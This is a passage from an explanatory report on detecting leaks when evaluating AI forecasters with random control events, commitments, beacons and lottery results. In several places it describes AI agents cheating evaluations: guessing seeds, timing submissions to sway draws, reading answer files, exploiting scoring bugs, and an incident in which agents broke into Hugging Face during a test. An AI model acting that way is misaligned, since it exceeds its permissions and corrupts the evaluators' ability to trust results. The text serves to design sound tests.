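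A commitment has to hide the outcome until the reveal and stop the researcher from switching to another outcome later. The fingerprint of a bare "yes" does not hide the outcome, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. An AI agent that can run code could do this in a fraction of a second.

The solution is to add a secret random string. The researcher hashes "yes" together with, say, 256 random bits, and publishes both the answer and the string at the reveal. Until then, nobody can find the answer by hashing "yes" and "no", because they don't have the string. Keybase's *cryptographic coin flipping* illustrates the idea with the message "I call heads. And I have a secret. I hate your lasagna." A random string is safer than a sentence like this, because an attacker might guess what people are likely to write.

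Each of the 400 events needs its own string. If they all shared one, every "yes" would have the same fingerprint, and revealing the first outcome would reveal the rest. *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment* presents a more elaborate scheme and proves it secure even if the person trying to read the commitment has unlimited computing power. The proof assumes that the person making the commitment can't find two texts with the same fingerprint.

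A commitment shows that the researcher did not change the outcomes, but not that they were random to begin with. A beacon can supply that randomness. For each event with even odds, the researcher commits to a secret random bit, then waits for a pulse and derives a public bit from it. The outcome is "yes" if the two bits differ. The researcher cannot control the outcome because they chose the secret bit before the pulse existed. Nobody else can work out the outcome without the secret bit. Lecture notes from Stanford use the same reasoning for two people who toss a coin at a distance. The first person's commitment fixes one bit before the second person picks the other at random, so the combined result is fair if the second person is honest.

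### The argument in four premises

The argument for control events has four premises:

1. The outcome is independent of all legitimate information, and its probability is known.
2. The forecaster gives a final answer before the outcome becomes legitimately available.
3. The forecaster cannot influence the draw.
4. The researcher has calculated the chance level correctly.

If all four are true, a forecaster that beats chance by too much or too consistently for luck to explain must have received illegitimate information about the outcomes. A model that gets 205 of the 400 events right gives no reason for suspicion.

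The Brier score shows why this follows. With *f* for the forecast and *o* for the outcome, as before, the expected score is

E[(*f* − *o*)²] = *p*(1 − *p*) + E[(*f* − *p*)²] − 2 Cov(*f*, *o*)

The first term is the chance level. The second is the penalty for stating anything other than *p*, and it is never negative. A forecaster can therefore beat the chance level only if the covariance of *f* and *o* is positive, meaning that forecasts tend to be higher for events that happen. The first three premises rule out the innocent explanations for such a connection.

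The agent that guesses the seed violates the first premise. The second can fail because of a time zone mistake. Suppose the outcome depends on the pulse at noon UTC on 1 December, but the researcher accepts forecasts until noon in New York. The pulse comes out at 7 a.m. New York time, so a model with web access has five hours to look it up without breaking any rule. The fourth premise fails if, for instance, the researcher uses events with a 0.3 chance of "yes" and treats 50% as the chance level for hits, although always answering "no" would be right about 70% of the time.

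### Influence over the draw

An AI agent that can edit the file of outcomes violates the third premise, but an agent may also influence outcomes less directly. If the program takes its seed from the time the agent submits a forecast, the agent can calculate which second will produce its chosen outcome and submit the forecast then. A pulse from a time fixed in advance removes this opportunity.

But someone else may be able to influence the draw on the forecaster's behalf. Suppose each of the 400 events has even odds and its own pulse, and the beacon's operator has seen the forecasts and wants the model to do well. Before issuing each pulse, the operator checks whether the result will match the model's answer. If it doesn't, the operator discards the pulse and issues a second one instead. The chance of a match rises to 1 − 0.5², or 75%, so the model gets about 300 events right without having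 received information about any outcome. The third premise therefore has to cover anyone who knows the forecasts, as well as the forecaster.

If the operator has not seen the forecasts but prefers "yes", the same trick violates the first premise instead. The probability of "yes" rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and a model that learns this from earlier results can improve its score by always answering "yes".

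A corrupted program running a randomness beacon could manipulate the output by choosing among candidate pulses. Kelsey and colleagues consider one that can obtain about 2²⁰ signatures a minute. Before each release, it could try around a million candidates and publish one with a property that only one in a million pulses has. As a defense, they suggest limiting how fast the signing device works.

Deriving all 400 outcomes from a single pulse would reduce the operator's power, because the operator could then make only one choice for all the events. The number of matches in a random pulse has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of a million pulses would have roughly 248 matches, well below 300 but still far too many to attribute to luck in an honest draw.

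An operator can also influence the results by withholding some of them. Suppose several people each commit to a secret number, and the draw combines the numbers once everyone has revealed theirs. The last person to reveal can work out the result first and refuse to reveal their number if they dislike it. Bonneau describes all distributed beacons as essentially patches for this attack. On the blockchain platform Ethereum, participants who withhold their contribution forgo a payment, but Bonneau cites work by Kaya Alpturer and Matthew Weinberg showing that withholding can still be profitable.

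With drand, any 11 servers produce the same number, so operators who refuse to take part can't change the result, although ten of them could stop the service. When two NIST-style beacons are combined, a dishonest operator can't change its value after committing to it, but it can still refuse to publish. Under the rules, users must then abandon the attempt.

The effect on a prediction test depends on what the researcher does when a draw is missing. Suppose again that each event has even odds and its own pulse, and that the operator withholds every pulse that would make the model wrong:

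| Rule for a missing pulse | Model's expected hit rate |
|---|---|
| Leave the event out | 100% of the remaining events |
| Use the next pulse, which the operator can't withhold | 75% |
| Count the event as a miss | 50% |

If the researcher leaves events out, every remaining outcome still came from a fair draw, so any false success comes entirely from the selection. Counting missing draws as misses removes any benefit from withholding them, but accidental breakdowns will then push the model's score below chance. The researcher should decide how to count missing draws before the test and report how many there were.

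## Why outcomes chosen by people or language models are unsafe

A researcher who needs 400 random outcomes might make them up or ask a language model for them. Either choice would break the first premise, that the outcome has a known probability and is independent of everything a legitimate forecaster could know. People and language models produce patterns when they try to be random, and a forecaster who knows those patterns or tends to produce the same ones can beat the supposed chance level without any leak. A language model that writes the questions can also reveal the outcomes through its wording, even if they came from fair coin flips.

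### Sequences that people make up

Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017), in *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?*, asked 118 people at the University of Manchester to type 200 imaginary tosses of a fair coin. The participants switched between heads and tails about 60% of the time, whereas a real coin switches 50% of the time. After three identical results in a row, they typically switched about twice as often as they continued.

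If the researcher types the 400 outcomes in this way and announces each one before the next forecast, a forecaster who always names the opposite of the last result will get about 240 right. That is four standard deviations above the 200 expected with a fair coin, and it would look like strong evidence of a leak.

Knowing that heads and tails are equally likely doesn't help people much. After a run of five heads, 80% of the participants would have bet on tails, although three quarters of those people also said that heads and tails were equally likely. Watching real tosses helped more. After one group watched 200 tosses in two blocks of 100, the ratio of continued runs to broken runs in their own sequences rose from 0.42 to 0.77. The ratio for a fair coin is 1, so even these people still ended a run of three about 56% of the time.

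### The Zenith Radio experiment

Shared habits can produce false successes even when the outcomes are random. Diaconis (1978), in *Statistical Problems in ESP Research*, discusses a test of telepathy in which radio listeners mailed in their guesses at a random sequence of playing cards. The proportion of correct guesses seemed far too high for luck, on the assumption that every listener guessed at random. But people's guesses follow common patterns, so the listeners' answers were not independent of one another. According to Diaconis, the results are not surprising under a better analysis.

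Suppose that 10,000 listeners try to guess the results of five coin tosses. There are 32 possible sequences, so about 312 listeners should get all five right, with a standard deviation of about 17. Now suppose that 10% of the listeners choose the same sequence. In one test out of 32, the coin will produce that sequence, and at least 1,000 listeners will be right. Because everyone is guessing the same five tosses, 10,000 answers provide much less evidence than they seem to. Similarly, asking ten versions of one language model about the same 400 control events does not give 4,000 independent results.

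When a fair coin determines the target sequence, the average over many such tests is still 312, because the popular sequence usually isn't the target. If an organizer with the same habits as the listeners makes up the target sequence, the average rises. It would be about 361 if 10% of people chose one sequence and the rest were spread evenly over the other 31.

Randomizing outcomes with an outside source prevents that second problem. Diaconis traces the use of randomization in paranormal research to Charles Richet and Francis Edgeworth.

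### Predicting free choices from brain scans

Neuroscientists have argued over a similar problem. In 2008, Chun Soon and his colleagues had people press a button with their left or right index finger, whichever they liked, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. *Free Will and Neuroscience* explains that the researchers trained a pattern classifier on this activity to predict the choice. According to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, the classifier was right 55–60% of the time, up to seven seconds before people reported becoming aware of their decision.

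Predicting people's choices from brain scans is impressive only if nothing simpler predicts them equally well. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, ran two replication studies and gave a classifier only each person's earlier choices. It predicted the next choice about as accurately as the brain scans had, so the brain-based classifier might have been detecting traces of the previous choice. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, raised the same doubt about a later experiment, in which people chose whether to add or subtract two numbers.

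Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, accepted that one choice predicted the next 62–64% of the time, partly because people slightly preferred one option. But they pointed out that a faint trace of the previous choice would not be enough. Suppose that the previous choice predicts the next one 63% of the time, and that a classifier detects only the previous choice, with accuracy *d*. Its accuracy for the next choice is then

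0.63*d* + 0.37(1 − *d*)

Reaching 60% requires a *d* of about 0.88. Soon and colleagues found no significant information about the previous choice in the same brain signals. This is good evidence against the explanation Lages and Jaworska suggested, but both sides agree that the choices were not independent.

The choices also looked more random than they were. Soon and colleagues estimated their Shannon entropy at about 0.95 bits per choice, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin flip. But an event with a 63% chance of going one way has the same entropy, and always guessing the more likely result would be right about 252 times out of 400.

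### Language models as random number generators

Most language models do worse than people at this. Zhao, Du and Wang (*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, 2026) asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 probability distributions, including a weighted coin and the bell-shaped normal distribution. Each model produced 1,000 numbers in one long answer and another 1,000 in separate requests, with no record of its earlier answers. The researchers then tested whether the numbers differed detectably from the requested distribution. With long answers, the best model passed for six of the 15 distributions and the median model for one. With separate requests, ten of the 11 models failed on all 15.

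The weighted coin was meant to give 1 with a probability of 0.7 and 0 otherwise. In separate requests, five of the models missed this target by 0.32. A model that always answered 1 would miss it by about 0.3, so these five probably gave almost no zeros. If a researcher used one of them to decide 400 events with a 0.7 chance of "yes", a forecaster who always answered "yes" would be right about nearly all of them, instead of the 280 expected by chance.

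In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked four models to toss weighted coins at 101 probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with 100 requests for each. The models' frequencies differed from the requested probabilities by about 0.2 on average, and longer written reasoning before the answer did not reliably reduce the error. One model, Llama 3.1, was much better at judging whether tosses produced by a Python program came from a coin with a given probability than at producing such tosses itself. A model's good performance at judging tosses is therefore no evidence that its own draws follow the requested probabilities.

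Xiao and colleagues reduced Llama's average error to about 0.06 by showing it candidate outcomes and asking it to accept or reject each one. But this method needs a supply of random candidates, and a researcher who has that supply doesn't need the model to choose outcomes.

A long sequence can have the right overall frequencies and still be predictable. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a long list of random digits and found a pattern that repeated every ten numbers. In such a list, each digit can appear equally often, but someone who has seen the first ten can make a good guess at what comes next.

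They also tested the consequences for an AI agent acting as a security patrol. The agent chooses one of four servers to inspect, and an attacker who has observed its habits chooses one to attack. The patrol's best strategy is to inspect each server a quarter of the time, which lets 75% of attacks through. The prompt told the models to select the servers with equal probability, and the researchers repeated it 1,024 times. From how often the models chose each server, they calculated that attacks would succeed 96.6% of the time against one Gemini model and 99.9% against two others, each of which inspected one of the servers in only about 0.1% of the requests.

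The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may make this worse. In two raw models that Gu and colleagues examined, no digit from 0 to 9 had a probability above about 14%. The corresponding assistant models each put roughly two thirds of the probability on a single digit. A Qwen3 model with its written reasoning switched off always answered 42 when asked for a random number from 1 to 100.

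### A forecaster with the same habits

Suppose a language model decides the 400 control events by "tossing a coin" and answers "heads" 70% of the time, while the researcher assumes even odds. A forecaster who always says "heads" gets about 280 right.

The forecaster doesn't even have to know about the preference. Suppose that it is another copy of the same model, and that it also says "heads" 70% of the time, independently of the first copy. Both say "heads" with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 and both say "tails" with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3. They therefore agree 58% of the time, which gives about 232 hits, more than three standard deviations above 200. In general, if the two copies choose among *k* outcomes with the same probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ, their chance of agreeing is

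*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²

This is larger than 1/*k* unless all the outcomes are equally likely.

Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions each and to spread the correct answers evenly over positions A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of its correct answers at C and 4.5% at A. Someone who always picked C would be right more than half the time without knowing any medicine. Another copy of the model that guessed with the same preferences would match at least 38% of the answers, whatever the split between B and D, compared with 25% if the answers were evenly spread.

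Using a generator from a different company doesn't reliably solve the problem, because several families of models share some habits. The Gemini models that Gu and colleagues tested also tended to put the correct answer at C, although GPT-4o preferred B in the study by Zhao and colleagues. These results don't directly measure how well one model can guess another's choices, since a model may have different habits when it predicts an outcome than when it generates one. But a researcher can't assume that the two models share no habits.

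Correcting for the generator's preference takes far more work than tossing 400 coins. The correction raises the chance level to match the preference, so if 70% of the outcomes are "heads", the chance level for hits becomes 280 instead of 200. But the preference depends on the wording, so the researcher would have to measure it separately for each of the 400 questions. When Xiao and colleagues stated the probabilities of both outcomes instead of only one, the average error of Llama 3.1 fell from about 0.25 to as little as 0.12.

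Making the model produce exactly 200 "yes" and 200 "no" outcomes is also not enough, because a forecaster may still be able to tell from a question which answer the generator is more likely to give. When Gu and colleagues asked models for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", the models tended to pick "up". When "up" and "down" came first in the list, they tended to pick "left" and "right" instead. The forecaster sees the same list in the same order, so it may be able to predict these choices.

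### Outcomes that show through in the text

A different fault can occur even if a fair coin decides the outcomes. Suppose the researcher tosses the coins first, then asks a language model to write a realistic question and a paragraph of background for each event. If the prompt includes the outcome, the outcome may influence what the model writes.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested how well models keep a secret out of their writing. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A second model read two stories with different secrets and picked the one that matched a given word, which it would get right half the time by chance. The secret word never appeared in any story, but for five of the seven models tested, the second model was right 64–79% of the time. When the secret was "lighthouse", for instance,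 Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens.

The other two models scored below 50%, and most of the rest did too under stronger instructions. When the researchers told the writers to avoid every theme associated with the secret, the stories moved conspicuously far from it. One writer with the secret "patience" wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at ninety. For GPT-5.4, the reader then picked the right story only 8.8% of the time, so someone who always chose the story the reader rejected would have been right about 91% of the time. Telling the writer to hide the outcome therefore does not solve the problem.

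The reader can be a different model from the writer. Claude Opus 4.6 matched secrets to DeepSeek's stories 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek did. How much freedom the task gives the writer matters more. Short jokes revealed nothing, largely because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was, and five-paragraph essays revealed the secret for only one of five models.

A language model's answers to unrelated tasks can also reveal a number it was told to keep secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight models to protect a secret number and then gave them ordinary, unrelated tasks. All eight refused to reveal the number when asked directly. The researchers trained other programs to infer it from the models' harmless answers, and tested those programs on secrets not used in training. The programs recovered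 two-digit secrets every time for two models. For Claude Opus 4.6, they recovered 82% of four-digit secrets in full, whereas a random guess would be right once in 10,000 attempts.

The models seem to have revealed the numbers by avoiding their digits. Of the eight models, those that more consistently kept the protected digits out of their answers also leaked more. These figures are the best case for decoding, since they come from the most revealing tasks and the most successful decoding method. Two of the models revealed nothing detectable about secrets of four or more digits.

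Neither experiment used forecasting questions, and the outcome of a control event is only a "yes" or a "no". A question built from a fixed template probably reveals little about the outcome, much like the stock jokes. A paragraph of invented background is more like the stories. Even a small leak could matter, because a forecaster who is right 57% of the time gets 228 out of 400 control events right, almost three standard deviations above chance. That score could also be a false alarm about the real questions, because the researcher created the leak while writing the control events.

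### Seeds in code that a model writes

Asking a language model to write a program that draws the outcomes is much better than asking it for the outcomes themselves, but the result depends on the seed.

Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code to draw random values. The code usually called a standard random number function without setting a seed. Yet separate runs kept giving the same results, possibly because the environment running the code used a fixed seed. If a researcher's outcomes came from such an environment, a forecaster with access to a similar one might reproduce them by running the same obvious line of code.

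The runs varied properly only when the prompt told the models to set a new seed each time, for example from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro followed this instruction well, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the line that sets the seed. A seed based on the time can also be as easy to guess as a short one, because a day has only 86,400 whole seconds for an agent to try.

Letting the model choose the seed reintroduces its biases. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked six models for random 16-character strings, which could serve as seeds. All six used some characters clearly more often than others. Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters in 1,000 strings. In another test, a Qwen model repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". Another copy of the model might well produce the same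 string, even though it looks random to a person.

### Drawing after the text is frozen

Writing the questions first and then drawing the outcomes at random avoids both the shared habits and the revealing text. The researcher finishes all the questions, including any background, and publishes a fingerprint of the file so that nobody can change it unnoticed. The researcher then draws the outcomes with a secure generator or a randomness beacon. A language model can still write the questions, because the outcomes don't exist yet when it writes them.

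Suppose the model invents a chess match and describes one player as much stronger. A forecaster will probably pick that player, and so will every other copy of the model. But the researcher decides the winner by tossing a coin after the description is complete, so the favorite still wins half the time. The writer's habits can affect which answer a forecaster gives, but not how often that answer is right.

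This works for a sealed draw as well as a later one, but in both cases the text must stay unchanged. An editor who knows the outcomes and tidies up the questions could introduce cues unintentionally, as the people who questioned Clever Hans did. If a question needs correcting after the draw, the researcher should draw a new outcome for it, whatever the old one was, and record the change.

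## Where a random outcome must be placed to expose a leak

A control event can reveal a leak only if its outcome could have reached the forecaster the same way as the answers to the real questions. The researcher therefore has to decide when to make the draw and where to keep the result.

### Later draws and sealed draws

An outcome drawn after the researcher records the forecast can't leak, because it doesn't exist yet. If the model still beats chance, someone may have changed the forecasts or tampered with the draw, a wrong clock may have let the model answer after the draw, or the analysis may be faulty.

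Suppose the model gets 200 of the 400 control events right. An assistant who can see the outcomes looks through the 200 wrong answers, decides that 60 are badly formatted, and asks the model for new ones. About half the new answers are right, so the total rises to 230, three standard deviations above chance. The assistant may have acted in good faith, but nobody checked the right answers for bad formatting as carefully.

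Random draws made after the model responds suit a live test, because the real answers don't exist yet either. They can also help disguise which questions are controls. In a backtest, the real answers already exist when the model responds, so later draws can't detect a leak of them.

The outcomes of a sealed draw belong wherever the real answers are, which is usually several places. The result of an election, for example, is in the model's training data, on news sites, in the researcher's question files and in the scoring program. The researcher has to put a random outcome in these places or find one that is already there.

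| Route to the real answers | Control that could expose it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Random results that many people published before the model's training ended |
| Web search | Random results that appeared online after the supposed date of the forecast |
| Question wording and selection | Outcomes that the question writer knew, in questions chosen by the same rule |
| File names and order | Outcomes that existed before a program named and sorted the files |
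| Answer store or scoring program | Outcomes in the same file as the real answers, graded by the same program |
| Feedback between questions | Several questions about the same draw |

If all 400 random outcomes are put in several places, a high score doesn't show which place leaked. The researcher could instead put a different 100 outcomes in each of four places. If the model then gets 52, 49, 97 and 51 right, the leak is in the third place. But small leaks are harder to detect in smaller groups. A leak that reveals 10% of the outcomes raises the expected score from 200 to 220 in a group of 400, an increase of two standard deviations, but from 50 to 55 in a group of 100, an increase of only one.

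### Lottery results as controls for training data

To expose a leak in a backtest of an existing model, a researcher needs random outcomes that were public before the model's training ended. A coin toss in the researcher's office won't work, because the result can't be in the training data. For later models, researchers can publish random answers and wait for the models to learn them, as some designers of AI benchmarks do with planted answers.

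Old lottery results can be used to test for a leak. In the US lottery Powerball, a machine picks one red ball from 26, so the chance of an odd number is exactly one half. The researcher asks the model to predict, as of the day before a past draw, whether the red ball will be odd. If a model without web access gets 240 of 400 such questions right, it has very probably learned some of the results in training.

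Other tests for this kind of leakage have trouble separating memory from legitimate knowledge. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI trading agents saw each event twice, with and without the company's name and the dates. The largest gain came from a model that could identify the company and had probably seen the outcome in training. But names also helped the agents choose which shares to buy after bad news, possibly by indicating what kind of company had fallen. The name and date of a lottery draw don't help a forecaster predict the number unless it has already seen the result.

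In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave three language models US figures for interest rates, inflation and growth and asked for forecasts a year ahead, changing only the date between prompts. In one example, they dated one prompt 15 May 2005 and another, with the same figures, 15 February 2030. In both, they told the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 except these figures. A model that followed the instruction should produce the same range of forecasts for both dates, but none of the three models passed this test.

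This fits the claim in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) that such instructions fail because models can't reliably date their own knowledge. However, Eliseev and Seleznev caution that a model may fail the test without any leak, for example because it associates certain years with science fiction. They partly checked this by moving the cutoff in the instruction close to the models' release dates and varying the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts usually changed less than they had between real and fake dates. A model can also pass despite a leak if it uses later knowledge in both forecasts and produces the same numbers.

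### How well a model would remember a lottery draw

Lottery questions are weak in a different way, because the model may not remember the numbers. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) measured how readily Llama 3.3 recalls past events. They gave the model a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day, with "unknown" also allowed as an answer. They measured recall as the total probability the model put on "up" and "down".

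The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 for Kodak on 29 July 2020. Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318% that day, after the company had announced a government loan to make drug ingredients on the previous day. The average recall score for stock movements in 2020 was about 0.88. The researchers also asked whether companies had increased their capital spending, which gets much less press coverage. The average for that question also peaked in 2020, at about 0.05.

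The model's training data ended in December 2023. Across 7,806 questions about share prices in 2024, its recall score never exceeded 0.0001. Gao and colleagues found that in the years covered by its training, the model's forecasts from news headlines predicted share prices better for companies and dates with higher recall scores. This relationship disappeared in 2024, as one would expect if memory had caused it.

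Newspapers print lottery numbers, but few people write about them afterwards, so they are probably closer to capital spending than to the Kodak story. The model also has to connect each number with the right date. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports on how well models recalled 100 past events from Kalshi, a prediction market. They did best on entertainment and worse on weather and politics, and sometimes they recalled an event but not its exact timing. One model correctly stated which song had replaced another on a music chart but got the dates of the charts wrong. A similar dating error would make a recalled lottery number useless.

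Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 60% of the real questions but only 5% of the lottery draws, and guesses the rest. If the real questions have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" outcomes, it gets about 80% of them right, but only about 210 of the 400 lottery questions, which could easily be luck. A chance-level score on lottery questions is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorized election results.

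False memories make the leak even harder to detect. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) identifies confident but wrong recall, rather than a lack of recall, as the main reason that models' forecasts differ from market prices. Suppose the model in the example also has false memories of another 10% of the draws, half of which are right by luck. It assigns a probability of 0.95 to each outcome it recalls, whether the memory is real or false, and 0.5 to the rest. Its average Brier score is about 0.258, slightly worse than the chance level of 0.25, even though it has really learned 20 of the outcomes.

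The researcher can do better by analyzing the confident answers separately, provided this is planned from the start. In this example, the model is right on about 40 of the 60 confident answers, compared with 30 expected by chance, a difference of about 2.6 standard deviations.

It also helps to choose draws that people wrote about. Many websites list the results of the coin toss before each Super Bowl, but there is only one such toss a year. With Powerball, the researcher can pick the draws with the largest advertised jackpots, because the lottery announces the jackpot before it draws the numbers. A famous draw can still be unfair. In the US draft lottery of December 1969, officials mixed the capsules poorly, and men born late in the year tended to be called up first.

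Half of the lottery questions should be about draws from before the model's knowledge cutoff, and half about draws from after it. If a model beats chance only on the older draws, it has most likely memorized them. If it beats chance on both, the researcher should suspect a different leak or a mistake in the test. Murphy (2026) points out in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* that larger models memorize more, so the comparison has to be repeated for each model.

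### Web search

Leaks through web search are common even when the researcher restricts the search by date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and searched for pages dated before each question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question with Google and repeated the search with DuckDuckGo for 389 of them. A language model judged whether each page contained later information. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 54.8% on DuckDuckGo.

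They also measured how much this helps a forecaster, using 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page with the answer. When the forecasting model read only pages with no later information, its average Brier score was 0.242, about the same as without any pages. When it read only pages with strong hints or the answer itself, the score improved to 0.108. A real forecasting system would usually read a mixture, so it might gain less. The same language model judged the pages and made the forecasts, so it could misread a page in the same way both times, but its judgments agreed reasonably well with those of two people who labelled 134 of the pages.

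El Lahib and colleagues found four ways in which later information gets past a date filter. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a database of missile tests, first published in 2017, that its editors had kept updating. It also returned a 2016 article whose box of related stories included a recent headline about a launch. Other pages gave a false date for their last update. A page can also reveal an outcome by omitting an event. For a question about a war between the US and Iran, Google found a timeline of the conflict up to 2025 that mentioned no war.

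Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, avoided the problem by recording search results while the questions were still open. They started with 150 questions from prediction markets in September 2026 and stored results from four search services every two days. Anything a service returned before an event must have been available before the event, even if the page had the wrong date or no date. After the outcomes were known, they repeated some of the searches for 60 questions with date filters. A Gemini model then made forecasts from each set of results.

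| Search results | Questions with the outcome revealed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the event | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, date-filtered afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, date-filtered afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, date-filtered afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |

Most of the 10% figure for the recorded results is not leakage. In some cases the outcome was clear before the official deadline, and in others the model judging the pages made a mistake, such as confusing two games between the same teams. Exa's filtered results were no safer than its unfiltered ones, largely because the filter kept undated pages. The improvement in Brier score with Serper was not statistically significant.

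Stronger filters leave far fewer leaks. Murphy combined a date filter with a language model that checked each result, and also restricted the data tools and blocked certain links. An audit found later information in 1.5% of the remaining results. *OracleProto* (2026) reports 1.37% in a sample of 10,000. These rates are per search result, so an agent that reads 100 results per question would see about 1.5 leaks on average, though some would have nothing to do with the answer.

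Lottery results can serve as controls here too. Many websites add each new result to a page of past numbers, so a date filter may fail on these pages as it did on the missile database. But every lottery draw produces a number, so a missing entry can't reveal the result. Lottery controls would therefore miss leaks like the one in the US–Iran timeline.

Lottery numbers would also fail to expose leaks through the order of search results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018. The city's virology institute featured prominently in the results, although it became widely known only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. A search engine may rank old pages higher because of what happened later, but a lottery number gives nobody a reason to look at older pages.

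A model can find a lottery result more easily than many real answers because it only needs the date. A high score on the lottery questions would therefore show that the filter had failed, but not how much the failure had helped the model on the real questions. A researcher who uses a stored collection of web pages can make the two kinds of question more alike by adding pages that report sealed draws and contain the same kinds of dating mistakes as the real pages.

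### Question wording and selection

Paleka and colleagues give an example of an overly detailed question based on past news. It asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Almost the only reason to ask this is that it happened. They estimate that more than 90% of the questions in the same dataset were too specific in this way.

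Drawing the outcomes after the text is complete, as the previous section recommended, keeps such giveaways out of the control events, so those events can't show whether the real questions contain them. To test the writing process, the researcher needs a second group of control events, with outcomes drawn before the questions are written. The researcher writes a short invented news report about each outcome and gives it to the same question writer who handles the real news. If the model beats chance on these questions but not on those with outcomes drawn later, the writer's questions probably reveal their answers.

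The rule for choosing questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues discuss a dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, which included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" This question could not resolve to "no" before 2036, so its presence in the dataset means the answer is "yes".

A simulation can expose this kind of rule. Suppose an event has a 0.5% chance of happening each month for 138 months, which gives it about an even chance of happening at some point. The researcher simulates 10,000 such events and keeps only those that resolve in the first eight months. About 390 remain, all of them "yes". The researcher can see the problem without asking the model anything. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

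### Files, answer stores and scoring programs

Careless file handling can give away answers. A file called "question_017_yes" is an obvious case, but the order of the questions can be just as revealing. If a spreadsheet lists every question with a "yes" outcome first, a model that recognizes a few real questions near the top and bottom can work out the pattern and answer the others.

The control outcomes have to be in the spreadsheet before any program sorts it or names the files. If the control events are sorted together with the real questions, the model will get nearly all 400 right. If the researcher adds them in random order at the end, the model will get about 200 right and the fault will go unnoticed.

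The text of a prediction-market question sometimes includes the address of the market's own page, which later shows the result. Murphy blocked these addresses. Testing whether such a block works requires giving each control event a link to a page that shows its outcome.

An agent that can run programs may find the file with the answers. To detect this, the researcher should keep the control outcomes in the same file and in the same format. If the controls were in a separate, better-protected file, the agent could read the real answers but not the controls, and the test would look safer than it is.

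An agent can also gain from access to the scoring program without reading the answers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers. Suppose a scoring program has a bug that gives a blank forecast a perfect Brier score of 0. An agent that discovers this can leave every answer blank. If the same program grades the control events, the agent will also score 0 on those instead of about 0.25, which would reveal the bug. A researcher who grades the control events by hand would miss it.

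### Feedback between questions

Some tests give a contestant its results before it has finished. If it can resubmit its answers and see the number it got right each time, it can change one answer at a time and learn every outcome from whether the total rises or falls. Sealed draws expose this as long as they count towards the total, because after enough attempts the contestant will get all 400 right.

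Information can also pass from one question to another. Paleka and colleagues describe a model trained on past questions, where the result of an election comes before a question about the primaries. The winner of the election must already have won a primary, so the model can infer an answer it was supposed to forecast.

To check whether a model learns results between questions, a researcher can use 200 coin tosses and ask about each one twice, in different words and some distance apart. Without feedback, the model should get about 200 of the 400 questions right. If it learns each result before it answers the second question about that toss, it will get about 100 of the first questions and all 200 of the second ones right, or about 300 in total. Asking about each toss only once would not expose the leak, because the result of one independent toss doesn't help predict another.

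Asking about each toss twice also increases the effect of luck on the score. A model that gives the same answer both times is either right twice or wrong twice, so the standard deviation of its score rises from 10 to about 14. A score of 225 would be 2.5 standard deviations above chance with 400 separate tosses, but it is less than 1.8 above chance when each toss is asked about twice.

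## Random answers planted in AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. Once its answers are online, later models can learn them in training. Researchers call this form of leakage "contamination", and several groups have built randomness into benchmarks to detect it. These benchmarks don't cover future events, but they are the closest working examples of the idea behind control events.

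### A ceiling on honest scores

In *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers*, Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2025) proposed rewriting each question so that it has several correct answers, then publishing one of them at random. In their example, the question "What is 3 times 6?" gains an instruction to randomly add 1 to the answer or subtract 1 from it, so both 17 and 19 are correct. A model that can multiply but hasn't seen the published answer will match it half the time on average, because it can't predict the random choice. On a benchmark of such questions, the best expected score for a model that hasn't seen the published answers is therefore 50%. A model trained on those answers may memorize them and score higher.

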